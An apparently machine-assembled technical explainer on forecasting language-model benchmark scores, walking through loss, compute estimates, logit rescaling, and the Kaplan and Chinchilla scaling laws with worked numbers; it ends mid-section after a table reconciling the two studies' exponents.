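# Forecasting AI benchmark scores: extrapolating scaling laws and predicting from other benchmarks

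## What are the two ways of forecasting a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, with a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Forecasting a benchmark score means estimating it before anyone has run the test. For language models, there are two main quantitative ways to do this. One extends a trend from smaller models, based on model size and the amount of text and computation used in training. The other predicts the score from the model's existing scores on other benchmarks.

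### What a language model learns to do

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. For the text "So long and thanks for", an illustrative model in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a computer picks one token from such a list, adds it to the end and runs the model again. It answers a question in the same way, starting with the question as the text.

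A model can be trained on any existing document because the document already contains the right answer, the next word. A training algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network so that this token would get a higher probability next time. The algorithm is reducing the loss, which *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, defines for one token as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. The model's loss is the average over a large amount of text, measured in nats per token (a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms), and lower is better.

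Two reference points help in reading such numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper from which scaling-law forecasting grew, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8. No model is expected to reach a loss of zero, because text is not fully predictable. For example, several words can reasonably follow "So long and thanks for", and no amount of training will let a model determine which one a given writer chose.

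Researchers measure loss on text they kept out of training, because a model could score well on text it had trained on by memorizing it. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens.

### Parameters, training tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. The number of parameters, N, is the count of adjustable numbers in the network. The number of training tokens, D, is the amount of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. (Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding tables out of N. These are the lists that turn each token into numbers on its way into the network, and the trends came out cleaner without them.)

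The third quantity is training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations that the run takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. C follows roughly from N and D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. A forward pass through the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

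Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Older papers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so this training run takes about 139 petaflop/s-days.

The rule is an approximation. For example, it ignores a part of the computation that grows with the length of the text in view, which Kaplan and colleagues judged to be small for their models. It is still good enough for official use. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidance in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs, the same number that multiplying by 6 gives.

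6ND does not cover post-training, which is everything developers do after the first long pass over general text. This includes teaching the model to follow instructions, steering it toward answers people prefer, and training it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Two models with the same C can go through very different post-training, and people usually want to know the scores of the released model, which is the result of that post-training.

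### What a score measures

The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas such as medicine and law. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random would get about 25%, which is called the chance level. The chance level is 50% on a yes-or-no test and practically zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems where the model has to produce the number itself.

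Scores near chance say very little about a model. On a hundred four-option questions, pure guessing will usually land somewhere between 21% and 29%, so a model with 28% may know something or may know nothing. To make tests with different chance levels comparable, researchers often rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

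On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2. One analysis in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses this formula and drops any model that scored within 5 points of chance on any benchmark, to keep noise out of the fit.

Scores also have a ceiling of 100%, and the practical limit may be lower if some of the official answers are wrong. Both the floor and the ceiling cause problems for straight-line forecasts. For example, if models have gone from 60% to 75% to 90%, extending the line gives a next score of 105%.

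The common remedy is the logit, which stretches the scale near both ends. For a score s in percent, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, write it as

logit(s) = log(s / (100 − s))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 99% has 4.6. Going from 50% to 55% moves the logit by only 0.2, while going from 94% to 99% moves it by 1.8. That seems right: in the second case the model has got rid of five in every six of its remaining errors. (A score of exactly 0 or 100 would have an infinite logit, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos first move such scores slightly inward. They leave the few benchmarks that report ratings instead of percentages as they are.)

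The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts a logit z back to a score. If a model's logit starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step, its scores are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, approaching 100% without reaching it. Many forecasts of benchmark scores are sigmoids, sometimes with an adjustable floor and ceiling. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fits such a curve to accuracy and estimates both limits from the data.

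### Power laws, and reading a curve beyond its data

Loss has no upper limit, so a different curve, the power law, suits it. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. As an invented example, suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs has a loss of 4.00, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.9. The losses at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs are then 3.60, 3.24 and 2.92. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by a little less than the one before, and halving the loss would take nearly four million times the compute.

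As a formula this is L = a × C^(−α), where the exponent α says how fast the loss falls (0.046 in the example). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − α log C

which is a straight line. Hence the habit of plotting loss against compute on log-log axes, where each step along either axis is a multiplication: a power law shows up as a line that one can extend with a ruler. Many researchers add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and then it is the loss above this constant that follows the line.

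Scaling laws are less general than their name suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes them as empirical regularities within a controlled family of experiments. They are useful as long as the architecture, data mix and the rest of the setup stay comparable from run to run.

Interpolation is estimating a value between measured points, and extrapolation is estimating one outside their range. With runs at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, an estimate for 3 × 10²⁰ is interpolation and an estimate for 10²⁵ is extrapolation. Extrapolation is much riskier, because curves that nearly match over the measured range can diverge beyond it. For example, a rival to the invented law above could pass through the same first and last points but have a permanent floor of 1.5 nats. The two curves never differ by more than 0.04 nats over the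 measured range, but at 10²⁵ FLOPs the invented law gives 2.13 nats and the rival gives 2.30. If the rival is the true curve, reaching 2.13 nats takes about twenty times more compute than the invented law implies.

### The two questions

One way to forecast a benchmark score is scaling-law extrapolation, which predicts the score of a model that does not exist yet. It fits a curve to the results of smaller models trained by the same recipe, as Kaplan and colleagues did for loss, and extends the curve to more compute. For example, a developer with a series of models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs could use it to estimate what the recipe would score on MMLU with 10²⁴ FLOPs.

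Developers want forecasts because they have to commit money to a training run before they see its results. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, forecasts of loss beyond existing runs guide decisions that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Often the decision is which data or training recipe to use, and developers can make it from a few cheap runs with each candidate if the results hold at large scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that developers would rather forecast the benchmark score than the loss, since a lower loss does not reliably improve performance on a task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) frames the problem in practical terms, as forecasting the score a developer can realistically expect after post-training, given a fixed budget for the first stage of training.

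Safety teams ask the same question in reverse, starting from a worrying score on a test of some dangerous skill and estimating how much compute a model would need to reach it. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* on the website of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, commits the developer to building scaling laws that forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the framework's capability thresholds. If the forecast is too high, the team will be unprepared when a model reaches a threshold, whereas a low forecast leads to some unnecessary caution.

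The other question is how an existing model would score on a test that nobody has run on it. Cross-benchmark prediction estimates this score from the model's results on other tests. If a new model has known scores on four tests of mathematics and coding, and dozens of earlier models have taken those four and a fifth, the earlier models' scores can be used to estimate the new model's fifth score from its other four. One way to do this for many tests at once is matrix completion, which fills the gaps in a large table of models' benchmark scores. Cross-benchmark prediction does not require N, D or C, which many developers do not publish.

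People who want to predict a score from other benchmarks are usually evaluators with limited budgets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that Qwen3.5 was released with 40 rows of language benchmark results and Kimi K2.5 with 43, a small fraction of the evaluations that a developer runs on intermediate versions. Evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. If a handful of tests could predict the other scores to within a few points, an evaluator could save the money for the cases that matter.

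*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2026 that tested forecasting from very few marked answers. An entrant's program estimates the probability that a particular AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly. The program may look at up to 31 of the system's marked answers, one at a time, and the organizers score its predictions after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. The predictions made after 0, 1 and 3 answers count for half of the total score, and they must rely almost entirely on prior knowledge about the system and about tests in general.

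### How to check a forecast

Researchers can test a forecasting method by hiding some results they already have, forecasting them from the rest, and comparing the forecasts with the actual results. In scaling work, the hidden results come from held-out models, typically the largest ones. (These differ from the held-out text used to measure loss, though the idea is the same.) For cross-benchmark prediction, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hide a random half of each model's known scores and predict them from the other half and from the other models' results.

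Hiding results at random makes the test closer to interpolation than a real forecast would be, because the remaining data will include models from the same months and of about the same strength as the hidden ones. A backtest is stricter because the method may use only older or weaker models to predict newer or stronger ones. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this by fitting curves to the weaker models and measuring the error on the stronger ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a backtest by date, predicting each new model's scores from a table of results from before its release. Even a backtest is easier than a real forecast, because the researchers already know the outcomes when they choose their formula.

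Forecast error is usually measured as the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 62% has an error of 5 points whether the result is 57% or 67%. An error that is small in points can still be large relative to the score. For example, a forecast of 6% for a model that scores 3% is off by 3 points but is double the true value.

Some authors report the mean error across forecasts and others the median, and the two can differ a lot. Five forecasts with errors of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 points have a median error of 4 and a mean error of 10. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the median because a few large misses would dominate the mean. This is reasonable for describing a typical forecast, but a safety team might care more about the largest error.

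Whether an error counts as good also depends on how widely models' scores vary. An error of five points is good on a test where models score anywhere from 10% to 90%. If every recent model scores between 85% and 92%, a forecaster could guess 88% every time and never be off by more than four points.

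## How did Kaplan et al. predict loss from parameters, data and compute?

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small language models and found that the loss followed simple formulas in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute. Researchers can use these formulas to calculate the expected loss of a much larger model before training it. The paper does not forecast benchmark scores.

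### Earlier power laws

Before Kaplan et al., Hestness et al. (2017) studied machine translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, and found that error in all four fell as a power law in the amount of training data. They trained networks on larger and larger subsets of the same datasets, which took roughly 50 years of GPU time. Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, but about 20,000 times as much with 0.07.

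Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design moved the whole line down without changing its slope, so the slope seems to depend more on the task than on the network. For language models that see each piece of text only once, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) reports an exponent of about 0.067, similar to a slope that Hestness and colleagues had found.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. Leaving aside a correction for very small models, which do little better than guessing, it is

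error ≈ a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains however large both become. They fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and predicted the full-size results with an average relative error under 5%. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, though. Kaplan and colleagues went much larger, and they added compute, which is what a developer actually pays for.

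### The experiments

The models were transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all of today's large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and its width is how many numbers it passes from one layer to the next for each token. The number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables, is about 12 × layers × width². The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. They varied the amount of training text from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each. That is 131 billion tokens in total, or about six passes over the full collection.

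Kaplan et al. first checked whether the shape of the network affected its loss, and found that it hardly did when the number of parameters stayed the same. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers, the shape of OpenAI's GPT-2. Only networks with a single layer or extreme proportions fell clearly off the trend. This makes forecasting much easier, because forecasters don't have to work out the best shape for a large model before predicting its loss.

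Loss did depend on the type of network. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, predicted early tokens in a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later ones less well. The formulas below therefore apply to transformers.

Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text that the models had not trained on. This loss fell along with the loss on WebText2, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. Two models with the same loss on WebText2 had about the same loss on the other texts, even if one was small and fully trained and the other was large and only partly trained.

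### One law for each bottleneck

Increasing either model size or the amount of training text helps little when the other is too small. Kaplan et al. therefore fitted separate power laws relating loss to parameters, data and compute, each in conditions where the other two were not limiting performance.

| Bottleneck | Conditions | Law | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Plenty of text; training continues until the loss levels off | L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss falls by 5% |
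| Text | A large model; training stops when the held-out loss stops falling | L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss falls by 6% |
| Compute | Plenty of text; the best model size for the budget; a small enough batch | L(C_min) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C_min)^0.050 | Loss falls by 3% |

C_min is a corrected measure of compute, in petaflop/s-days. The first law gives a loss of 2.38 nats per token for a model with a billion parameters, and the second gives 2.82 for a billion tokens of text. The early stop in the second law matters because a model that keeps training on a small amount of text starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text rises again.

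The large constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on how the text is split into tokens. The exponents are more informative, but the evidence for them is uneven. The compute law covers eight orders of magnitude, the parameter law six, and the data law little more than two.

None of the three laws includes a floor, a minimum loss above zero, so each must eventually fail as the predicted loss approaches zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this but could not estimate a floor because they saw no sign of the trends flattening. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, later found clear floors for images and video. They still could not estimate one meaningfully for language, even with data from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than the largest model in the first study.

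### What C_min corrects for

In each training step, the algorithm processes a batch of tokens, averages the parameter adjustments computed from them, and updates the parameters once. Small batches give noisy averages, so training takes many steps but wastes little compute. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens add mostly redundant information.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had put this trade-off into a formula. To reach a given loss in S steps, a model has to process E tokens, where

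(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps that could possibly reach that loss, and E_min is the fewest tokens. For example, a run that takes twice the minimum number of steps also needs twice the minimum number of tokens. The batch size at that balance point, E_min / S_min, is called the critical batch size. Kaplan and colleagues found that it depends on the loss and not directly on the size of the model:

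B_crit = 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/0.21) tokens

This gives about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 2.5 million at a loss of 2.5.

Most of their runs used the same batch of 524,000 tokens throughout. That was too large for the weakest models, which wasted much of their compute, and fine for the strongest. (They could not simply have trained at the critical size, because it depends on the loss that a run is aiming for.) So they calculated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches:

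C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

The correction reduces the compute by about two thirds at a loss of 4, but by only 17% at a loss of 2.5. Because it is larger for weaker models, it flattens the line and lowers the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 33% with the first exponent and by 29% with the second. Kaplan and colleagues recommend the corrected law for predictions.

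### Two quantities at once

Real training runs often have more than one bottleneck. For a limited model trained on limited text, the paper gives

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. (The values differ a little from those in the table because this is a separate fit.)

Kaplan and colleagues chose this form for three reasons. First, it reduces to the law for parameters when text is unlimited and to the law for text when model size is unlimited. Second, the formula still holds if a change in how text is split into tokens rescales the loss. Third, the penalty for having too little text shrinks in proportion to 1/D when D is large, as expected if the penalty comes from random noise in the sample. They call the third reason speculative. The main argument for the formula is that it fits the data, except on the smallest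 datasets, which had about 20 million tokens.

As an example, take a model with a billion parameters. With unlimited text its predicted loss is 2.32, and with 2.2 billion tokens it is 2.62. Making the model ten times larger lowers the first figure to 1.95 but the second only to 2.55, because the larger model has run out of text to learn from. To keep this penalty negligible, the paper's rule is that D should be at least 5,000 × N^0.74. This means about 23 billion tokens for a billion parameters, and about five times as much text for a model eight times larger. (Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite, that data must grow faster than model size.)

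The other joint formula describes a model partway through training, with more text than it can use:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S_min)^α_S

Here α_N = 0.077, α_S = 0.76, N_c = 6.5 × 10¹³ and S_c = 2,100. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever. The second is the extra loss that remains after the equivalent of S_min steps with very large batches. A model with a billion parameters would eventually reach a loss of 2.35 nats. Its predicted loss is 2.65 after 10,000 steps and 2.40 after 100,000, so training beyond that point would lower the loss by at most about 0.05.

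### From learning curves to the compute law

L(N, S) and the critical batch size are enough to derive both the compute law and the best way to split a compute budget between a larger model and longer training.

A run with S steps and a batch of B tokens processes B × S tokens, so its compute is C = 6 × N × B × S. With C fixed, a larger model must train for fewer steps. The larger size lowers the first term of L(N, S) and the fewer steps raise the second, so the predicted loss is lowest at an intermediate size.

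To find it, suppose that N grows by 1% and the number of steps shrinks by 1%. The first term falls by α_N percent of itself, and the second rises by α_S percent of itself. At the best size these two changes cancel:

α_N × (first term) = α_S × (second term)

(The batch size depends on the loss too, but at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so this has no effect on the result.)

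Since α_N / α_S is about 0.1, the second term should be about a tenth of the first. The best use of a compute budget is therefore to stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues compare this with training until the loss is within 2% of that final value, which they take as typical. Stopping early reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger but 65% less compute.

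Under this rule, both terms are fixed shares of the total loss. This tells us how everything has to grow as the loss goes down:

- N ∝ L^(−1/α_N), from the first term
- S ∝ L^(−1/α_S), from the second term
- B ∝ L^(−1/α_B), from the critical batch size, with α_B = 0.21

Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so the exponents add up:

C ∝ L^(−(1/α_S + 1/α_B + 1/α_N))

Solving for the loss gives L ∝ C^(−α_C), where

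α_C = 1 / (1/α_S + 1/α_B + 1/α_N)

With the paper's values, this is 1 / (1.3 + 4.8 + 13.2), or about 0.052. (The paper gives the derived value as 0.054 in the main text and 0.052 in an appendix.) The direct fit to the training runs gave 0.050. The close match suggests that the formulas are consistent with each other, but it is not an independent test, since both numbers come from largely the same runs.

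The derivation also gives the best model size for a budget, N ∝ C^(α_C / α_N). The rounded constants above put this exponent at 0.68, the paper's main text has 0.71, and a direct fit to the runs gave

N ∝ C^0.73

The batch size grows as C^0.24 and the number of steps only as C^0.03. So with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text, in nearly the same number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice in 2022 and recommended much more text.

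According to the paper's formulas, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute than a model of the best size to reach the same loss.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer has 1 petaflop/s-day to spend. The compute law gives

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 1)^0.050 ≈ 2.66 nats per token

The recommended model has 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 20 billion tokens. With 1,000 petaflop/s-days the calculation is

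L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 1,000)^0.050 ≈ 1.88 nats per token

and the recommended model has about 200 billion parameters, trained on about 130 billion tokens. In terms of probabilities, the first model gives the correct next token about 7% on average and the second about 15% (these are geometric averages, which is what the loss measures).

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

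A small error in the exponent changes a forecast of the loss only slightly, but it greatly changes a forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the true exponent were 0.054, the loss at 1,000 petaflop/s-days would be 1.83 instead of 1.88, starting from the same 2.66. Halving the loss would take about 375,000 times the compute instead of a million times. An error of 3% in the loss corresponds to an error of about 80% in the compute. This sensitivity affects estimates that use scaling laws to predict when a model will reach some threshold.

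### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their own laws cannot all hold forever. Under the recommended split, the amount of text grows slowly with compute. But the law for text sets a limit on how low the loss can go with a given number of tokens, and the compute law eventually predicts a loss below that limit. The paper's rounded constants give these values:

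| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the compute law | Tokens used | Lowest loss possible with that much text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 20 billion | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 69 billion | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 240 billion | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 830 billion | 1.49 |

The last row is impossible. The two predictions cross at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with a model of about 10¹² parameters and a loss of about 1.7 nats, so at least one of the laws must fail at or before that point. The crossing point is very uncertain because the two lines meet at a shallow angle, and the paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

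Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text. If so, the lowest achievable loss would be about 1.7 nats.

Henighan and colleagues revisited the problem with image models, where the same contradiction appears, and proposed a less dramatic explanation, though they did not claim to know it was right. Small models need several passes over a text to learn what they can from it. Larger models learn more from the first pass, which is part of why loss falls so steeply with compute. Once a single pass is enough, this source of improvement runs out, and loss then falls more slowly, following the law for the amount of text.

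The 2020 essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* adopts this explanation and uses L(N, D) with a single pass over the data for models above a trillion parameters. The formula may be too optimistic at the smaller scale of GPT-3, because GPT-3 used about six times the minimum compute that the formula implies for GPT-3's loss.

When the paper came out, the crossing was far beyond any existing model. Llama 3.1 405B has since used some forty times the compute at the crossing, or about 420,000 petaflop/s-days by the 6ND rule. But Meta trained it on far more text than the paper recommends for that much compute, so the contradiction doesn't apply to it.

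### How GPT-3 compared with the line

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran the first big test of the power law within months, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Training the largest, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. They extended the earlier trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute and saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law.

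Henighan and colleagues give the law that fits these new models, (3.47 × 10⁸ / C)^0.048. At GPT-3's compute, it gives a loss of 1.73 nats, compared with 1.76 from the original law. The match is partly luck, because GPT-3 had a different mix of training text and a context window twice as long, and both affect the loss. The slopes are a fairer comparison. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10.5% under the new law and 10.9% under the original, which is very close agreement for an extrapolation over a factor of a hundred.

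Later checks were more mixed. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) plots loss against the number of parameters for a series of DeepMind models. The losses of models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but the loss of the largest, Gopher, was clearly off it on many texts. The line predicted Gopher's loss well on a collection of books but poorly on a collection of summaries. The researchers could not tell whether the trend had bent or Gopher had not trained for long enough. This ambiguity is a problem for forecasting because a law that holds only for properly trained models is hard to refute or rely on.

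OpenAI had more success with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code shortly after training started. It extrapolated from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its formula differed from the 2020 one by including a constant for the part of the loss that more compute can't remove.

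### Trusting the line

Kaplan and colleagues chose power laws because they fitted clearly better than alternatives such as a logarithm, but they had no theory to explain why. The first caveat they list is that, without a theory, it is hard to know in which circumstances the laws can be trusted. They found the laws for model size and compute especially mysterious.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) later derived one of the three laws for text from the statistical properties of language. The predicted curves match those of small transformers trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, but the work doesn't cover the other two laws or larger models.

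Kaplan and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, but they may have missed another setting that matters at large scale. They also did not try higher learning rates for short runs, where they might have worked better. The computation left out of the 6ND rule can become significant when the text the model processes at once is very long compared with the width of the network.

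For benchmark forecasts, the most important warning from Kaplan et al. is that smooth improvement in the loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which technologies are behind it. The same pattern soon appeared in GPT-3. The loss fell steadily across its eight models, but *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* notes that their scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words did not improve at all at first and then rose very fast.

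Loss is averaged over billions of tokens, very few of which are the answers to sums, so a model can go from failing at addition to mastering it with almost no effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues left to later work the question of whether a lower loss leads to better results on useful tasks. To predict a benchmark score, a forecaster needs a second curve, from loss to score, fitted to data that the 2020 paper does not contain.

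## What must hold for a loss forecast to be right?

A forecast of a large model's loss is right only if the fitted curve keeps its shape and the small models are about as well trained, for their size, as the large one will be. The large model must also divide its compute between parameters and text as the forecast assumes, and the data and training recipe must stay the same. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions since 2020, and the best-known test overturned the advice of Kaplan et al. on how large a model should be.

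### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with a formula of the same form as that of Rosenfeld and colleagues:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, or floor. In principle it is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains once a model knows every pattern. The second term is the extra loss from a model being too small to represent all the patterns, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. Here N includes the embedding tables, unlike in Kaplan et al.

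Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the constants to

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this gives 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53 nats per token. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the second term would fall to 0.16 and the third would stay the same.

### Splitting compute between size and text

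For a given budget, the best split makes α times the second term equal to β times the third, by the same balancing argument as in Kaplan et al. The best N then grows as C^(β / (α + β)), which is about the square root of C because α and β are nearly equal.

Hoffmann and colleagues did not rely on the formula alone. They also looked up which of their runs had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and in a third analysis they fixed nine budgets, varied the model size within each and located the minimum. The exponents for N were 0.50 from the lowest-loss runs, 0.49 from the fixed budgets and 0.46 from the formula, against 0.73 in Kaplan et al. The gap widens quickly with compute:

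| Advice | Parameters, for 10 times the compute | Tokens, for 10 times the compute | Parameters, for 1,000 times | Tokens, for 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan et al. | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann et al. | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 32 times | 32 times |

The new advice is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were each trained on fewer than two. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the same compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%.

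Besides having a different split, Chinchilla used a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) than the other model and stored its parameters more precisely during training. A trial on a smaller model showed that these two changes lower the loss by themselves. A cleaner comparison used two models trained with 10²¹ FLOPs each, one with 2.8 billion parameters and the other with 4.7 billion, about the size that Kaplan et al. would recommend. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

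With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The formula also implies that a run that divided its compute well between parameters and training data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. The loss difference of only 0.03 nats accompanies a 7.6-point difference on MMLU, which suggests that a benchmark forecast based on loss needs a very precise loss forecast.

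*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often depart from this ratio because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Forecasting the loss of such a model requires its actual parameter count N and token count D, because a law that uses compute alone assumes the best split between them.

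### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan et al. to the learning rate schedule, but two later studies found that the schedule explains little of it. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan et al. used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point.

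Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, which is that Kaplan et al. left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings make up a much larger share of small models. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with a billion other parameters has about 47 million in its embeddings, while a model with one million others has nearly 5 million. Leaving them out distorts the trend at the small end, where many of Kaplan et al.'s models were. Pearce and Song generated artificial training results from the Hoffmann formula, over the range of sizes in Kaplan et al. When they analyzed these results without counting the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan et al.'s 0.73. They then trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

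In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan et al. set-up and changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Their starting point corresponds to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan et al. had before correcting for batch size.

| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan et al. | 0.84 |
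| Also counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

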